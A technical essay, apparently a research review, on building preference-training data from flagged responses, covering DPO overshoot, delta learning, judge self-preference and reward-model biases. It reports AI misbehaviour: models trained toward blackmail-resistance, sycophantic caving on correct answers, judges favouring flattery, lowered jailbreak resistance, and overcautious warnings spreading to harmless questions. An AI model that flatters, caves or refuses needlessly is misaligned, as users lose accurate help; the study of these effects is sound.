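Self-distillation may also overshoot. Each update moves the model toward the answers it gives after reading the message, without the exponent that makes DPO exaggerate differences at low β. But the current model generates those answers, so the target changes during training. In tests with simulated users who wanted a particular style, the trained model sometimes matched that style better than the original model did with a full description of it in the prompt. This is desirable when one user wants short, casual answers, but less desirable when the model has misread what thousands of users meant.

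In a related test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a series of simulated users, one of whom disliked answers that opened with praise. The model adapted to each preference in turn and largely kept what it had learned before. So the method can reduce a habit when someone objects to it, but real users rarely complain about praise.

### How much of the revision comes from the complaint?

In one WildChat conversation, a user asks for 20 summer camp themes, then for "20 more make them creative". The second message sets the number of themes but leaves the model to choose all 20 and decide what counts as creative, which is hard to define. A complaint about a wrong date or a missing condition in a database command gives the model much more specific guidance, because only a few changes would satisfy it.

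The RLHI results give a rough measure of the effect on training. The complaint accounted for about 30% of the improvement on users' own conversations and about 4% on the general benchmarks, so most of the measured improvement came from elsewhere. These percentages are shares of a score, not of the text, and a complaint about one fact could matter a great deal to the person who made it while barely affecting a benchmark.

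The part that the model fills in can be helpful. Before they built the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the model resisted a temptation to misbehave, which reduced misbehaviour in their tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions about ethics and removed the instructions before training, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The model behaved correctly in both datasets, so both would have satisfied a complaint such as "don't blackmail anyone". The improvement came from the reasons the model gave for its choice, which the complaint wouldn't have specified.

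A developer who wants the complaint to determine more of the revision can ask for smaller changes. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) guided a small model solving maths problems with either a complete reference solution or a critique that copied the model's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued in the same style. In their examples, the reference solution made almost every token of the model's answer less likely, even when the answer was entirely correct, because it used different wording and notation. The critique changed the probabilities mainly around the error.

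Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique and 30.6% with the reference solution. The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy report each method's best result during training, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They also found that when a critique quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the model tended to copy the mistake, and training reinforced it.

The same approach should help when the revision becomes half of a preference pair, because text the generator leaves unchanged can't distinguish the two responses. This works best for local faults. Addressing a complaint that an answer is condescending may require changing every sentence, which lets the model introduce many more of its own habits.

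Before training, a developer can also measure how much the complaint affects the revision. The generator revises a sample of flagged responses twice, once with the real complaint and once with only a request to improve the answer. Suppose that 30% of the flagged responses open with praise, compared with 46% of the revisions made with the complaint and 45% of those made without it. Almost all of the extra praise then comes from asking this model to revise, so better complaints won't remove it.

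## Taking the chosen response from another model

A model that never learned that ibuprofen interacts with some blood pressure drugs can't mention the risk, no matter how many times it tries. A stronger model probably can, which is the usual reason to have a different model write the chosen responses. But training then picks up on every difference between the two models, not just knowledge of drug interactions. Their responses may also differ in length, formatting and how readily they agree with the user.

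### Three bold sections over two

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested how much a small difference between chosen and rejected responses can change a model's behavior. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct respond to prompts by writing answers with an exact number of bold section headings, and checked the counts with a program. They then trained the same model on these answers and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

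| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised, on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised training on three-section answers lowered the model's section count towards three. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a two-section one, raised the count to 81. Every chosen response had one more section than the rejected one, and nothing in the data indicated an upper limit. In one published answer, the trained model put almost every word in bold.

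The last two rows are controls. Training on pairs with equal heading counts barely changed the model's use of headings, so DPO doesn't add headings by itself. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses nearly eliminated headings, so the labels determined whether headings became more or less common.

The jump is probably unusually large. Geng and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length in tokens. For a 500-token response, their β of 5 or 10 is therefore equivalent to 0.01 or 0.02 in standard DPO, which constrains the model much less than the usual 0.1. They also kept the settings that did best on a validation set, presumably those that produced the most headings. Supervised training on nine-section answers gave an average of 24.6 sections. Imitation can't explain that, so a few runaway answers may have inflated some of the averages.

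### Learning from two weaker models

Geng and colleagues hypothesize that the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, can improve a model even when neither response is better than its own. They tested this on general ability by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family answer 50,000 prompts. Training the larger model to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs instead lowered it to 63.2, and supervised training on its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

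The gain is small, but the reversed run matters to anyone working with flags. Its rejected responses came from the model being trained and its chosen ones from another model, as they do when a separate generator replaces flagged responses. The other model was weaker, and the trained model got worse. Flagged responses are worse than a model's typical answers, so a weak generator might still produce better ones, but a developer shouldn't assume it will.

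Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had received only supervised training. Tülu 3's developers had built their preference data by collecting answers from many strong models and paying about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues instead collected answers from two small models and always used the larger model's answer as the chosen response.

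| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Trained model's average | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 79.1 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best cheap dataset matched the original, although its chosen responses came from a model no better than the one in training. Even chosen responses from a model 11.4 points worse produced a gain of 2.1 points. When GPT-4o compared the two Qwen models' answers, it agreed with the fixed rule 80.5% of the time. The researchers read some of the pairs and found that the larger model gave more detail, showed its reasoning more often, and was sometimes right where the smaller one was wrong.

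Jailbreak resistance (last column), which measures how well a model withstands prompts designed to get around its safety training, fell most with the data that most improved the other scores. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than its smaller partner (57.6 against 71.1), so the trained model may have learned that difference too. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one, and training on that pair still lowered resistance by 8 points. The researchers suspect that the prompts, which all the datasets shared, were partly responsible.

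### Why the delta can help, and when it can't

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning works for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier trained by logistic regression. Two teachers label the same examples, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. Each update moves the student along the difference between the teachers' parameters.

Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher align with the correct answer, where 1 is perfect. Training starts to help when:

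(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. Random errors hardly overlap when the model has many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with 70% and 60% accuracy will improve a student with 80% accuracy. Training must also stop early enough, or the student begins to learn the teachers' errors.

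Language models tend to make the same errors because they learn from much of the same text. In the 80% example, if the two teachers' errors are unrelated to each other, a correlation of only about 0.16 between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors is enough to make training harmful. A better teacher that makes many of the same errors as the student could therefore be a worse source of chosen responses than its accuracy suggests.

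### How good does the chosen response have to be?

Pan and colleagues seem to contradict all this, because they found that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They argue that we can't reasonably expect a model trained with DPO to write much better answers than the chosen ones.

Both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the comparison is unusually direct. In their clearest test, Pan and colleagues used a reward model's scores to vary the quality of the chosen response separately from the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. When they held the gap at about 3.5 points and raised the chosen responses' average score by 2.2, the trained model's AlpacaEval score rose by 8.7. When they kept the chosen responses the same and widened the gap from 1.9 to 3.5, the AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.4.

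Geng and colleagues' data partly reconcile the two findings. They built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and found that performance rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Above that level, a wider gap shouldn't help much, which is what Pan and colleagues found. The quality of the chosen response also mattered, but mainly when it came from a model much weaker than the one being trained. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the trained model's own, better ones added little.

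Many of the answers in Pan and colleagues' main dataset come from older models, so the lower-graded ones may well fall below that threshold. The weakest pairs still produced more than half the AlpacaEval gain that the best answers did.

The benchmarks also differ. Improving the chosen responses raised scores most on AlpacaEval, where biases shared by the grader and the judge may have inflated the gain. The same change added only about 1 point each on GSM8K, a test of school maths, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. AlpacaEval counts for one eleventh of Geng and colleagues' average.

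The findings still disagree in part. Pan and colleagues' scores kept rising between the second-best and best grades, where a threshold would predict little change. But the ceiling they suggested doesn't hold in general. Tülu scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval after it was trained to prefer answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which itself scores 17.8. Pan and colleagues got almost the same score, 36.5, from their best responses.

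For someone replacing flagged responses, this suggests using a generator at least as good as the model in training, without paying much for one that is far better. Training on pairs in which both responses are very strong can even make a model worse. Tülu got worse when Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the rejected answers were better than its own and training made them less likely.

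### When the source gives the answer away

A fixed rule about which model wins has a weakness that has nothing to do with average quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how often someone could pick out the chosen response from one irrelevant feature. If the feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen model's answers and p_r of the rejected model's, the accuracy is:

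accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

If the generator opens 60% of its answers with praise and the flagged responses do so 30% of the time, a guess based only on the praise picks the chosen response in 65% of pairs. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower that rate. Averages over the whole dataset can also hide such differences. For example, a generator might use more headings than the model for maths and fewer for code. These differences could cancel out in the average, but training could still exploit both.

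In Curci and colleagues' experiments, the fixed rule did badly. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points across four benchmarks from its original preference data, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. When the answers to the same prompts were replaced with new ones from a single pair of models, the score fell by 0.1 points on average over the several pairs tested. During training, models learned to tell chosen from rejected responses about 27 percentage points more accurately on the single-pair data than on the original data, but they didn't get correspondingly better at the tasks.

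Length could reveal which model wrote an answer. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length, but formatting could still reveal the source. On maths questions, a simple classifier given only features such as bold text and hash marks scored 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another, where 0.5 is chance.

These results are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success, though they agree with Huang and Goyal's finding that a fixed order can make models worse than they were before training. Geng and colleagues trained a different model, tuned their settings carefully and reported the best of five random seeds. In their best dataset, the chosen responses were also slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the length difference did not encourage longer answers. Nobody has tested which of these differences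 explains the disagreement.

Curci and colleagues found a partial fix that needs no judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew each pair from two different tiers, so a middle-tier model's answer could be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. Compared with single pairs, this improved the average for three of the four models they trained. Gemma 2's gain, for example, rose from 0.8 points to 2.0. All of them still did worse than with the judged data.

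### What Olmo 3 learned from Qwen

The developers of the open model Olmo 3 combined both approaches. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter version include 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B's response was automatically chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected responses from those generated by a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations.

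*Olmo 3* (2025) explains how its developers arrived at this mixture. They first updated their older recipe with better generators, but the results didn't improve. They needed a strong contrast between the two responses, so they designed the judged pairs to preserve it. The two kinds of pair helped with different tasks, so they used both. Without filtering, the data had a length bias, and in at least a fifth of the pairs the two responses differed by more than 500 tokens.

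Blank and colleagues found that training on these pairs also made models more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with a message such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." Olmo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs reduced the rate to 0.6%.

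Qwen3-32B gives in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of this ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained model gave in (R² = 0.76). The target formula predicts this kind of relationship because it depends on how often one source does something relative to the other.

Reading the pairs wouldn't have revealed the problem. Only 4% had more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, none of them an example of caving in. A judge found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a user's false belief, it was usually the rejected one. When Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, using a method that had worked for another fault, the trained model still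 gave in about as often.

The model may not have learned sycophancy as such. Larger models in these families tend to be more sycophantic, but they also follow instructions better, and several of the challenges told the model to correct itself. A model that had only learned to follow instructions more readily might behave the same way. Either way, nobody asked for the change. Supervised training on the same chosen responses produced less than half the increase, so most of it depended on the contrast with the rejected responses.

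Judged pairs from a varied pool did less damage. Used alone, they produced less than half of Olmo 3's increase, and Tülu 3's official preference training, which used only judged pairs, slightly reduced the rate. The rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues rebuilt Tülu 3's data with the two Qwen models.

### Safety training with a stronger model's answers

Fixed pairings have failed most clearly in safety training, where flags are also most common. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the source of the pairs. They gave the models 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge whether the model had fully complied. The table shows the average for the six models.

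| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decided the order | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Model's own | Fixed rule | 57% |
| Larger open model's | Model's own | Fixed rule | 55% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | Fixed rule | 54% |
| Dataset's original answer | Dataset's original answer | People | 26% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | Reward model | 22% |
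| Model's best | Model's worst | Reward model | 14% |

Using GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses led to almost four times as much harmful compliance as using the small models' own answers, even though GPT-4o's were presumably safer. The choice of recipe made little difference to general benchmark scores, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the failure.

Wang and colleagues blame how easily the chosen and rejected responses could be told apart. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier separated the chosen and rejected responses with hardly any overlap. They conclude that the models learned to recognise GPT-4o's style rather than what makes an answer safe. The safest models came from data that were moderately hard to separate. When the two responses were too similar, the pairs probably carried too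 little information about safety.

They then tried to remove the obvious shortcuts from the human-preferred pairings for one model, which had complied 51% of the time. Compliance was 49% when they matched the average lengths, 60% when they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant, so the model wasn't mainly exploiting any one of these.

A simpler explanation for part of the failure is that, under the fixed rules, nobody checked that the model's own answer was worse. All six models had already been through some safety training, so some of their rejected answers were probably sound refusals, and training then made those refusals less likely. The pool of 11 models also mixed sources, but a reward model compared the answers, and compliance was 22%. Most of the improvement over the fixed rules therefore came without restricting the data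 to one model.

A developer with harm flags avoids this mistake, because a person has marked each rejected response as unsafe. The chosen and rejected responses still differ in style.

### Matching the two halves

The most direct remedy is to ensure that which model wrote a response doesn't predict whether it was chosen. A developer could collect flags on the generator's answers as well as those of the model in training, so that each model supplies both chosen and rejected responses. Alternatively, the model in training could restate the generator's answer in its own words, keeping the facts about ibuprofen but losing most of the generator's style. These suggestions follow from the experiments, but none of these studies tried them on flagged data.

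Matching length and format is easier, and it is worth doing because both can be strong giveaways. For instance, a developer can drop pairs with very different lengths and ask the generator to follow the flagged response's layout. Wang and colleagues' attempts show that this may not be enough.

Another approach is to have the stronger model edit the flagged response as little as possible, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). For example, the stronger model might change "Yes, that's fine" to "Ask a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can interfere with some blood pressure drugs", without adding praise or two more paragraphs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also proposed anchored preference optimization (APO), a family of losses that gives the developer more control over whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. The loss alone won't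 remove a generator's habits. Blank and colleagues tried two versions of APO on Olmo 3's data, and the resulting models were at least as sycophantic as those trained with DPO.

Training can overshoot the intended change even when the pairs are perfectly matched. In the bold-heading experiment, one model wrote both responses, and the number of headings was the only intended difference, but the trained model went from 6 headings to 81. Similarly, if thousands of edits each add a warning, the trained model may start adding warnings when it answers harmless questions. Matching the responses keeps unwanted features out of the difference between them, but the developer still has to decide how much of the wanted feature is enough.

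### Running the controls

A better benchmark score after training doesn't prove that the chosen responses were better. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, had one model write right and wrong solutions to 3,500 maths problems, then trained another on every combination. Training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised its average accuracy from 71.1% to 73.0%, but training it to prefer wrong solutions to right ones also raised its accuracy.

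Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. That may be true, but it doesn't easily explain why the reversed pairs helped, unless the wrong solutions were better reasoned. Some of the gain may come from preference training on maths solutions, regardless of which solution in each pair is marked as chosen. A developer who had tried only one order would have attributed the whole gain to the labels.

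The first control is to train a second copy of the model on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. If a score rises in both runs, the choice of which response to prefer can't explain the whole gain. If a behavior moves in opposite directions in the two runs, as sycophancy did for Olmo 3, the difference between the paired responses is probably causing it. With flagged data, the swapped run teaches the model to prefer responses that people marked as bad, some of which may be harmful, so that model should never be used outside the test environment.

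The second control should show the effect of changing the source alone. In Geng and colleagues' equal pairs, both responses had three headings. The equivalent here is a set of prompts for which people judged both the model's answer and the generator's to be acceptable. The developer trains a copy of the model to prefer the generator's answer on these prompts alone. No one flagged the rejected responses, so if this copy becomes more flattering or gives in more easily, the cause is the generator rather than the flags. Geng and colleagues report that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 pairs takes four to six hours on a single server, so each control adds less than a day at that scale.

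## Checking the chosen responses before training

A developer can filter the generated replacements before using them as chosen responses. If nobody has approved them, the filter has to confirm that each one fixes the fault that caused the flag and adds no new fault.

These checks are separate because a replacement can pass one and fail the other. One answer about ibuprofen might clearly explain its interaction with blood pressure tablets, then tell the user to stop taking the tablets. Another might be polite and harmless but still leave out the interaction.

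If a replacement response keeps the original fault, both responses in the pair contain it, so the model learns little about that fault and the pair is mostly wasted. Training makes a fault more common if the replacement adds it, because only the chosen response then contains it.

Checking for the original fault is fairly narrow when there is a written complaint, because a judge can read the complaint and decide whether the new answer deals with it. After a bare thumbs-down, the judge has to guess what was wrong. Checking for new faults is open-ended, and a judge that looks for only one fault will miss the others. For example, the judge that checked Gemma's calm answers passed one that flattered the user and used a number that wasn't in the puzzle.

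Asking a judge about each criterion separately doesn't make it more accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers. Asking about each of five criteria in its own call barely changed the judges' agreement with people, and lowered it by 3 points when the judges also had to explain their judgments. Separate checks are useful because they show the developer which one a replacement failed.

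### How a filter changes the target

A filter also changes the target distribution of the training. Suppose acceptance depends only on the replacement, and the filter accepts response y with probability a(y). The chosen responses then follow g(y) × a(y), rescaled to add up to 1, and the target distribution gains a factor of a(y)^(1/β).

If a judge accepts 90% of the warnings that open with praise and 80% of the plain ones, the ratio of praise-first to plain warnings rises by a factor of 1.125. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the original ratio by 1.125^10, or about 3.2. A reader of the accepted responses would not notice a bias this small in the judge.

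A developer can use the same effect to remove a habit. In the earlier example with a separate generator, the ratio g/μ was 2.63 times as large for warnings with praise as for plain warnings. A filter that kept every plain warning and a random 38% of the warnings with praise would make the two ratios equal, because 1/2.63 is 0.38. This works only for habits the developer has thought to count.

### Judges that favour their own text

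Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text like its own more than the text's quality justifies. It matters here because developers often use the same model, or a closely related one, to write the replacements and to check them.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a good answer would not be mistaken for a model favouring itself.

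All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria hardly changed the gap. Showing the models who wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names does little to prevent this bias. The models were probably responding to style or to shared ideas about what makes a good answer.

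Physicians haven't finished reviewing these answers, so a model that disagrees with the other seven could be right. Random error might also explain some of the smaller gaps. The two Qwen models wrote the lowest-ranked answers, and a judge that ranked at random would place its own weak answer near the middle, which would look like self-preference. Random error can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because its answers already ranked near the middle.

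Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the self-preference in earlier studies came from poor judging. They took cases where a judge's own answer was the worse one, then replaced it with another model's equally unsuccessful answer. On 50 multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, it gave its own answer an average of 62% of the vote and other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only about 19 of the 62 points depended on who wrote the answer. Across all the experiments, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

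This is only partly reassuring for someone building a filter. A judge that can't detect a bad answer will let it through regardless of its source, and switching to an unrelated judge helps only if that judge can detect it. The remaining self-preference is smaller, but it does a different kind of harm by selecting for the generator's habits.

More precise questions don't remove self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an answer that failed a criterion if they had written it. Separate yes-or-no questions are still worth using because they showed less self-preference than direct comparisons between two answers.

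On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, the bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit, and stronger for communication than for accuracy. The criterion "Does this answer flatter the user?" describes a fault and concerns communication, so self-preference is likely to do the most damage in the check for new faults.

### Using several judges

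In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Mikhailov and colleagues found that majority votes agreed with people slightly less well than the best single judge. These results are compatible, because a vote can cancel preferences that differ between families but not errors that the judges share.

Their judges shared many errors. When one of the five best was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict the human annotator had rejected. Only one person labelled each pair before a second checked it, so some of these disagreements may be human mistakes.

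The judges' explanations did little to help people spot errors. When a judge was wrong, people who read only its explanation could identify its verdict 87% of the time, and the explanation pointed to the correct verdict only 2% of the time. A developer therefore learns very little from skimming the explanations and finding them sensible. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, judges kept the same verdict only 64.8% of the time, so any filter that compares two answers should run each comparison in both orders.

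### Biases in reward models

Reward models are a popular filter because they take little compute to run. In the work on revising answers based on user complaints, most of the gain came from filtering with a reward model. But these models give higher scores for some features that people don't value.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a model rewrote answers to add more of it, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

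The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with 50% for random guessing. This suggests that they are poor at judging whether a stylistic change is an improvement. The pairs differed mainly in style, so the result doesn't show that the models do as badly on ordinary answers. General-purpose models acting as judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

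Training reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature reduced their disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was largest for vagueness and jargon, but disagreement over flattery rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found similar problems in five reward models, four of them close to the best available. As a simple repair, they tried finding the direction in a model's internal activations that separated examples with a feature from examples without it, then removing the component along that direction before the model calculated its reward.

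| Bias | What the reward models did | Did the repair work? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An older model favoured long answers; some newer ones chose a short wrong answer over a long right one | Yes |
| Overconfidence | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer began with an expression of doubt | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Agreed with a user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of questions they could otherwise get right | No |
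| Model-specific style | Rewards rose or fell with a text's similarity to particular models' writing | No |

The style effect was weak on average, with correlations of about 0.1, though they were 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. The training formula could still amplify an effect this small.

Sycophancy is a particular problem when the filter sees the user's complaint, because a reward model that favours agreement with a mistaken user won't reject a generated response that repeats the mistake. Overconfidence is a problem for the ibuprofen question because a good answer might say that the risk depends on which tablets the user takes, and a filter could reject that answer in favour of a confident, wrong one.

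Developers can test their own filter in the same way. They can add praise to 100 accepted replacements, change nothing else, and count how often the filter scores the new version higher.

### What the judge has to know

Filtering relies on models being better at recognising a good answer than at writing one, a difference called the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A factual gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. A computational gap exists because many solutions are easier to check than to find. An aesthetic gap exists when someone can recognise fine writing they couldn't produce, but nobody can measure this gap objectively.

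Davidson and colleagues studied the factual kind by training eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, but with enough training they could usually do both. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they forgot how to produce the answers sooner than how to recognise them.

A filter is most useful for facts that a model has half learned. If the model has never learned that ibuprofen interacts with blood pressure drugs, it can neither mention the interaction nor notice that a replacement leaves it out. If it knows the interaction well, the generator will probably include it anyway. A model that has half learned the interaction may leave it out when answering a general question but confirm it when asked directly.

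Davidson and colleagues also retrained the models on changed facts. The models then gave the new answer, but still judged the old one correct when asked about it. A judge with this problem could approve a replacement that gives outdated medical advice.

The gap between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to produce them may also be smaller than developers assume. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models are often no better at telling their own good answers from bad ones than at producing good ones. Another survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls the quality of the filter a critical bottleneck and warns that using one model as both generator and judge may amplify its biases.

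Some arithmetic shows what a filter needs. Suppose 20% of the replacements are faulty.

| Faulty responses rejected | Good responses rejected | Faulty share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 13.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 5.3% |

In the third row, 10 faulty and 64 good responses remain out of every 100, and 10/74 is 13.5%. The second row shows that a filter can discard half the data without lowering the share of faulty responses. To lower it, the filter has to reject faulty responses at a higher rate than good ones, which requires information that the generator lacked or didn't use. That information could come from a direct question about the interaction, a drug database, a set of tests for code, or a person.

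The filter can help even if it judges responses correctly less often than the generator writes good ones. In the third row, the judge is right about only 74% of the responses, while 80% of them were good before filtering. Davidson and colleagues measure the gap by subtracting the second figure from the first, so here it is negative. The filter still cuts the share of bad responses by about a third, because the developer can easily replace the good responses it loses.

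A developer can estimate both rejection rates by planting faults in responses that people have already approved. The estimates apply only to the kinds of fault that the developer plants.

### What 300 human readings show

A fairly small amount of human reading can put a limit on how many faulty responses got through. If a share p of the chosen responses is faulty, the chance that n random ones contain no fault is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest fault rate that is still plausible after a clean review, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

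p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean review would have less than a 5% chance. The approximation 3/n also gives 1%.

| Responses read, no faults found | 95% upper bound on the fault rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If reviewers check 300 out of 20,000 responses and find no faults, as many as 200 of the 20,000 (1%) could still be faulty. This upper bound rises to 1.6% if they find one fault and 2.6% if they find three. Fixing the faulty responses in the sample doesn't lower the bound, because the other 19,700 are unchanged.

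The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 2%. Reviewers should therefore have the time and knowledge to check a claim about drug interactions, which may take several minutes. At three minutes each, 300 responses take 15 hours.

The bound also applies only to the dataset as a whole. If 2% of the prompts are medical, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them, and six clean answers only show that the medical fault rate is probably below 39%. A developer worried about medical advice should draw a separate sample of medical prompts.

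Even careful reviewers can easily miss a habit. An opening compliment may be acceptable in each answer they see, so they would have no reason to mark any answer as faulty. Someone still has to count how often such compliments appear in the chosen and rejected responses.

### Testing whether people prefer the replacement

Reviewers can also compare each replacement with the flagged answer, preferably in random order and without knowing which is which. If there were no real preference, the replacement would win half the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect a true win rate of p is:

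n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. For p = 0.55, the sum in the brackets is 0.98 + 0.418 = 1.398. Squaring that and dividing by 0.05² gives about 780 comparisons.

Stronger preferences take far fewer comparisons to detect. A 60% win rate takes about 194 and a 70% win rate about 47. Ansari and colleagues calculated that they needed about 114 to have a 90% chance of detecting a 65% win rate. The formula gives 113 for that case, using 1.28 instead of 0.84 to account for the higher chance of detection.

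Ties don't favour either side, so they increase the number of comparisons needed. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators declared a tie on overall quality in 13.8% of comparisons. At that rate, getting 780 decisive comparisons would take about 905 in total.

A 55% win rate would still be a poor result, even if the test detected it clearly, because people would have preferred the flagged answer in 45% of pairs and training would push the model the wrong way on all of them. Huang and Goyal's experiment showed that a fixed order can make a model worse when a reward model ranks about three pairs in ten the other way.

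Setting a limit on the share of bad pairs is more useful than testing for a 55% preference. It takes fewer comparisons and sets a much higher standard. If reviewers prefer the flagged answer in 20 or fewer of 300 random comparisons, the developer can be at least 95% confident that the true share of bad pairs is below 10%.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

A small sample of human labels can also correct a judge's results on the full dataset. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general method, prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with a model's predictions on many unlabelled items.

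Suppose a judge finds faults in 4% of 20,000 replacements. People check a random 300 and find faults in 18, or 6%, while the judge had found faults in 9 of the same 300, or 3%. The judge's rate was 3 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the full dataset is 4% + 3% = 7%.

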